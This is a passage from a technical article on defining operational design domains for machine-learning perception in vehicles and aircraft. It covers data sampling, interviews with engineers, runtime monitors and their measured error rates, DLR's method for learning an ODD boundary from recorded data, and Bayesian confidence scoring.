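Safety engineers also care about severity. Developers can account for it by giving severe cases more weight in the error that training minimises, or by including more images of them. Abrecht and colleagues, who describe both approaches, call the second an "adjusted exposure".

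Suppose the team considers a miss on a rainy night three times as serious as any other, and so includes three times as many images of rainy nights. These images now make up about 14% of the training set instead of 5%, and the change may well produce a safer detector. But if the team builds its test set in the same way, the detector will appear to miss 4.3 pedestrians per 1,000, although the true figure for town A is 2.75. Counting each rainy-night result as one third corrects the estimate. The team can do this only if it has kept a record of how it chose the images.

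Showing the network every rainy-night image three times gives those images more weight in training but adds no new pedestrians. Recording three times as many images could add them.

A sample that matches the distribution of inputs on the road isn't always the best one for testing either. Abrecht and colleagues mention tests of how one factor affects performance. To measure the effect of a wet lens, for instance, a tester would learn more from equal numbers of inputs recorded through wet and dry lenses than from a random sample with hardly any wet ones.

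### What engineers report

Practitioners often have difficulty before they choose proportions. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people about how they define operating conditions for perception functions that use machine learning. Seven worked for automotive suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company, and one for the Swedish Transport Administration.

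All 13 interviewees accepted the J3016 definition of an ODD but complained that there was no standard format for writing one. Their procedures for defining an ODD also differed. One interviewee started from what the function should do, explored the conditions in which it would operate, and derived the ODD from those. Another started from an ODD, worked out what the function could do within it, and adjusted both until they were consistent.

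Several of the problems directly affect data collection. Phrases like "good weather conditions" were unclear. Developers were often left out of defining the operating conditions. People had to make assumptions about those conditions but often didn't record them as assumptions, so developers could not tell these assumptions from facts. For example, if whoever writes an ODD assumes, without saying so, that all roads have street lights, the people collecting data have no reason to look for unlit roads.

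The interviewees also had no accepted way to show that an ODD was complete. Some teams therefore started with a very narrow ODD and widened it in small steps as they proved the system safe, which could make development unnecessarily slow.

The complaint about formats is partly out of date. The ISO taxonomy appeared in 2023 and OpenODD 1.0.0 in 2025, but neither requires authors to write down their assumptions.

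For a later study, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who develop critical machine-learning systems for vehicles and telecommunications. One agreed that an ODD translates into data requirements, but wanted to know how much of the data "should be in darkness", and how much in rain or snow. Another had been told to collect data in varying weather and wondered what that meant. Six interviewees said that requirements for variety or criteria for completeness were missing. Some companies selected data according to habits that nobody had properly documented.

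The share of a test set recorded in darkness should match the share of driving done in darkness, or differ in a way that the team can correct by reweighting. The right share for training data depends on how difficult darkness is for the network and how serious its mistakes there would be.

Other interview studies report similar difficulties. The 19 participants in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* had trouble specifying data and annotations, and detecting when a vehicle is inside its ODD or leaving it. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. The ODD and the available driving data shaped these companies' test plans, but practitioners still struggled to judge whether their scenarios were adequate and when they had enough evidence. Because the samples are small, and Song and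 colleagues found seven of their nine interviewees through existing contacts, the studies can show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

### Inside the ODD and in-distribution

Wet nights were inside the shuttle's ODD but not in-distribution for a detector trained on dry afternoons. The reverse can happen too. Suppose a company builds a car for European cities and excludes motorways from its ODD. It trains the perception network on recordings from both cities and motorways, all made before electric scooters became common. All four combinations can then occur:

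| | In-distribution | Not in-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Parked cars on a dry city street at noon | A person riding an electric scooter |
| Outside the ODD | A motorway on a clear day | A Chinese traffic sign |

The traffic sign example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review that also describes two kinds of weakness inside an ODD. Developers may have too little data for some conditions, or incorrect data. The network may also have learned the wrong thing from good data.

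Ganesh Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* gives an example of how much an unfamiliar input can matter. A network checks images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for No Entry signs, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 consecutive images. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses, which would leave the sign unconfirmed, is about 5 in 100,000. The permitted limit is 20 in 100,000.

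In unfamiliar light that is still inside the aircraft's ODD, the network might miss the sign in 20% of images, twice the earlier rate. The system's chance of failure would then rise nearly 80-fold, to about 390 in 100,000.

Images taken moments apart are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and assumes independence only to set requirements, not to verify them. In the extreme case where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the system would miss 10% of signs even in familiar light.

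### What each monitor misses

An attribute monitor compares measured conditions with the ODD. In the European car, it would prevent automated driving on a motorway but would not react to the scooter, because every attribute is within its limits. It would also miss droplets on the lens and any change in an attribute the car cannot measure.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares new images with the training data. It might flag the droplets, but it would not flag the motorway. Whether it flagged the scooter would depend on what it measured. A scooter hardly changes the average brightness of an image, for example. Neither monitor would help if the network missed a pedestrian in a dark coat on an ordinary street, despite having trained on many similar images.

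The French team tested such monitors on runway detection. Its attribute monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. Its familiarity detector measured the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each image, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training data. A third monitor checked for unusual values inside the network as it made its prediction. This monitor is meant to detect inputs outside the network's "model scope", the team's term for the inputs that a particular network handles correctly.

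On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made a mistake in 20.2%. The monitors had the following effects, calculated from the team's results:

| Monitor | Share of mistakes rejected | Share of correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Attributes | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
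| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The team emphasises that the monitors complement one another. Together they reject almost half of the network's mistakes, but also 39% of its correct results. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate at 20.2%. The attribute and familiarity monitors did little better, since the network was still wrong on 19.5% of the images that passed both. In this experiment, then, images that were inside the monitored part of the ODD and looked familiar were not noticeably safer.

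This is a harsh test of an attribute monitor, which is mainly meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for, not to predict mistakes. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor could not check the weather because the dataset had no records of it.

The familiarity detector was more useful when the team degraded the images. With moderate defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42% of the images, and the detector rejected every image. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, but the detector rejected only 16% of the wrong results and 22% of the correct ones. The attribute monitor could not detect any of these changes because the aircraft's position and angle stayed the same.

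If false alarms make a vehicle reject many good images, it will often have to slow down or hand over control. The team considers the availability it achieved too low for safety-critical use. In the 2023 interviews by Heyn and colleagues, one engineer pointed out that monitors need computing power, which is scarce in a car.

Researchers use these terms differently. The French team reserves "out-of-distribution" for checks on the input, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for checks on whether the network's outputs look unusual or inconsistent. Two products sold as out-of-distribution detectors may therefore catch quite different errors. The 2026 paper also defines model scope differently, by whether the features the network relies on for its prediction are present in its internal representation.

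### Learning the boundary from recorded data

In some companies, the available data already influence the ODD, according to Heyn and colleagues' 2023 interviews. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) turn this into a formal method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Instead of asking experts for limits, they construct the ODD around conditions that have been recorded:

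1. Describe each recorded condition by numbers, such as altitude and speed. Mark any records known to be outside the ODD, and set some of the others aside for the last step.
2. Merge records that are the same to within the precision of the recording equipment.
3. Place a bell-shaped function around each remaining record. Its value is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide functions, and isolated ones get narrow functions.
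4. Combine the functions into a single score, the affinity.
5. Narrow the functions near the records marked as outside, until the affinity at those records is below a chosen limit.
6. Choose a threshold that excludes only a small share of the records set aside earlier, such as 10%. Any condition with an affinity at or above the threshold is inside the ODD.

If αᵢ(x) is the value at condition x of the function around record i, the affinity is:

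α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For example, if two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The method estimates the boundary of the recorded conditions, not their probability density. An affinity of 0.8 means that a condition is close to recorded ones, not that it occurs or that the system works there 80% of the time. Because the second step merges repeated records, a condition recorded 10,000 times affects the shape of the affinity no more than one recorded once. The method keeps the number of visits only as evidence of coverage. Frequencies do affect the threshold, because the records set aside for the last step keep their original proportions. If 90% of them came from level flight, the threshold would mainly reflect level flight.

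The DLR researchers first tested the method on artificial ODDs with known shapes. For an ODD made of two separate regions, they measured the overlap between the learned and true regions as a share of their combined area. This overlap was 86% for their method and 49% for a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. The hull also includes the empty space between the regions.

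They then applied the method to a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. In tests with a million conditions for each part, more than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But the recordings did not cover large parts of either ODD, and with the threshold set to exclude 10% of recorded conditions, the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

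In a further test, the researchers removed one region from the vertical ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from this region, while the new method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The new method's figure fell to 0.55% when it had examples of what to exclude. Results were less stable with sparse data in five dimensions. At a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true ODD was at most 3% with the standard width setting but reached 59% with another.

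A boundary learned in this way shows where data exist, which does not establish that a system is safe there. If a fleet has driven hundreds of hours on nights too dark for its camera, the learned ODD will include those nights unless someone excludes them. Eichenseer and colleagues compared the camera's range with the distance that regulations require, and would exclude such nights from fast driving however much data the fleet had collected. The DLR researchers recommend their method as a supplement to expert judgement. The method uses only the parameters in the records, so it cannot reveal a property that nobody measured.

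### Confidence that depends on the conditions

A monitor can also use attributes to adjust how far the system trusts its perception. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* develops this idea for a self-parking car. The method starts from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, traces the events that could lead to it, and links each event to attributes that could contribute, such as fog, lighting or the car's speed.

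The resulting diagram becomes a Bayesian network, which also includes the completeness of the training data and the detector's uncertainty. The researchers estimate this uncertainty by running the detector several times with different parts randomly switched off. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulations can refine them. As the car drives, its sensors supply the current attributes and the network calculates a confidence score.

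Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector works correctly with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.7 in rain. If the sensors report rain, the score is 0.7, regardless of how often it rains locally. If the rain sensor fails, the network uses the local frequency of rain instead. The score is then 0.89 in a town where it rains 3% of the time and 0.84 in one where it rains 30% of the time.

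A weakness of the completeness measure is that adding irrelevant samples lowers the score, because it divides the number of times relevant scenarios occur in the dataset by the total number of samples. If 200 of 10,000 images show pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, that scenario scores 2%. Adding 10,000 images of empty car parks would halve the score, even though the dataset would still contain the same 200 pedestrian images.

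The researchers also use simulated drives to refine the ODD's limits automatically, and some of the resulting rules look doubtful. One pair of rules covers speeds above about 57 km/h in heavy rain. It places the car inside its ODD if visibility in fog is below about 2.6 km and outside it if visibility is better. This is the reverse of what an engineer would expect, and the speed is well above normal parking speeds. The rules may reflect quirks of the simulated drives rather than real limits.

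The researchers demonstrated the whole system in the CARLA simulator by changing the weather during drives and calculating confidence scores as the car moved. They give no figures for how often a low score coincided with a detection error, so it is unknown whether the score would drop when the system missed a pedestrian.
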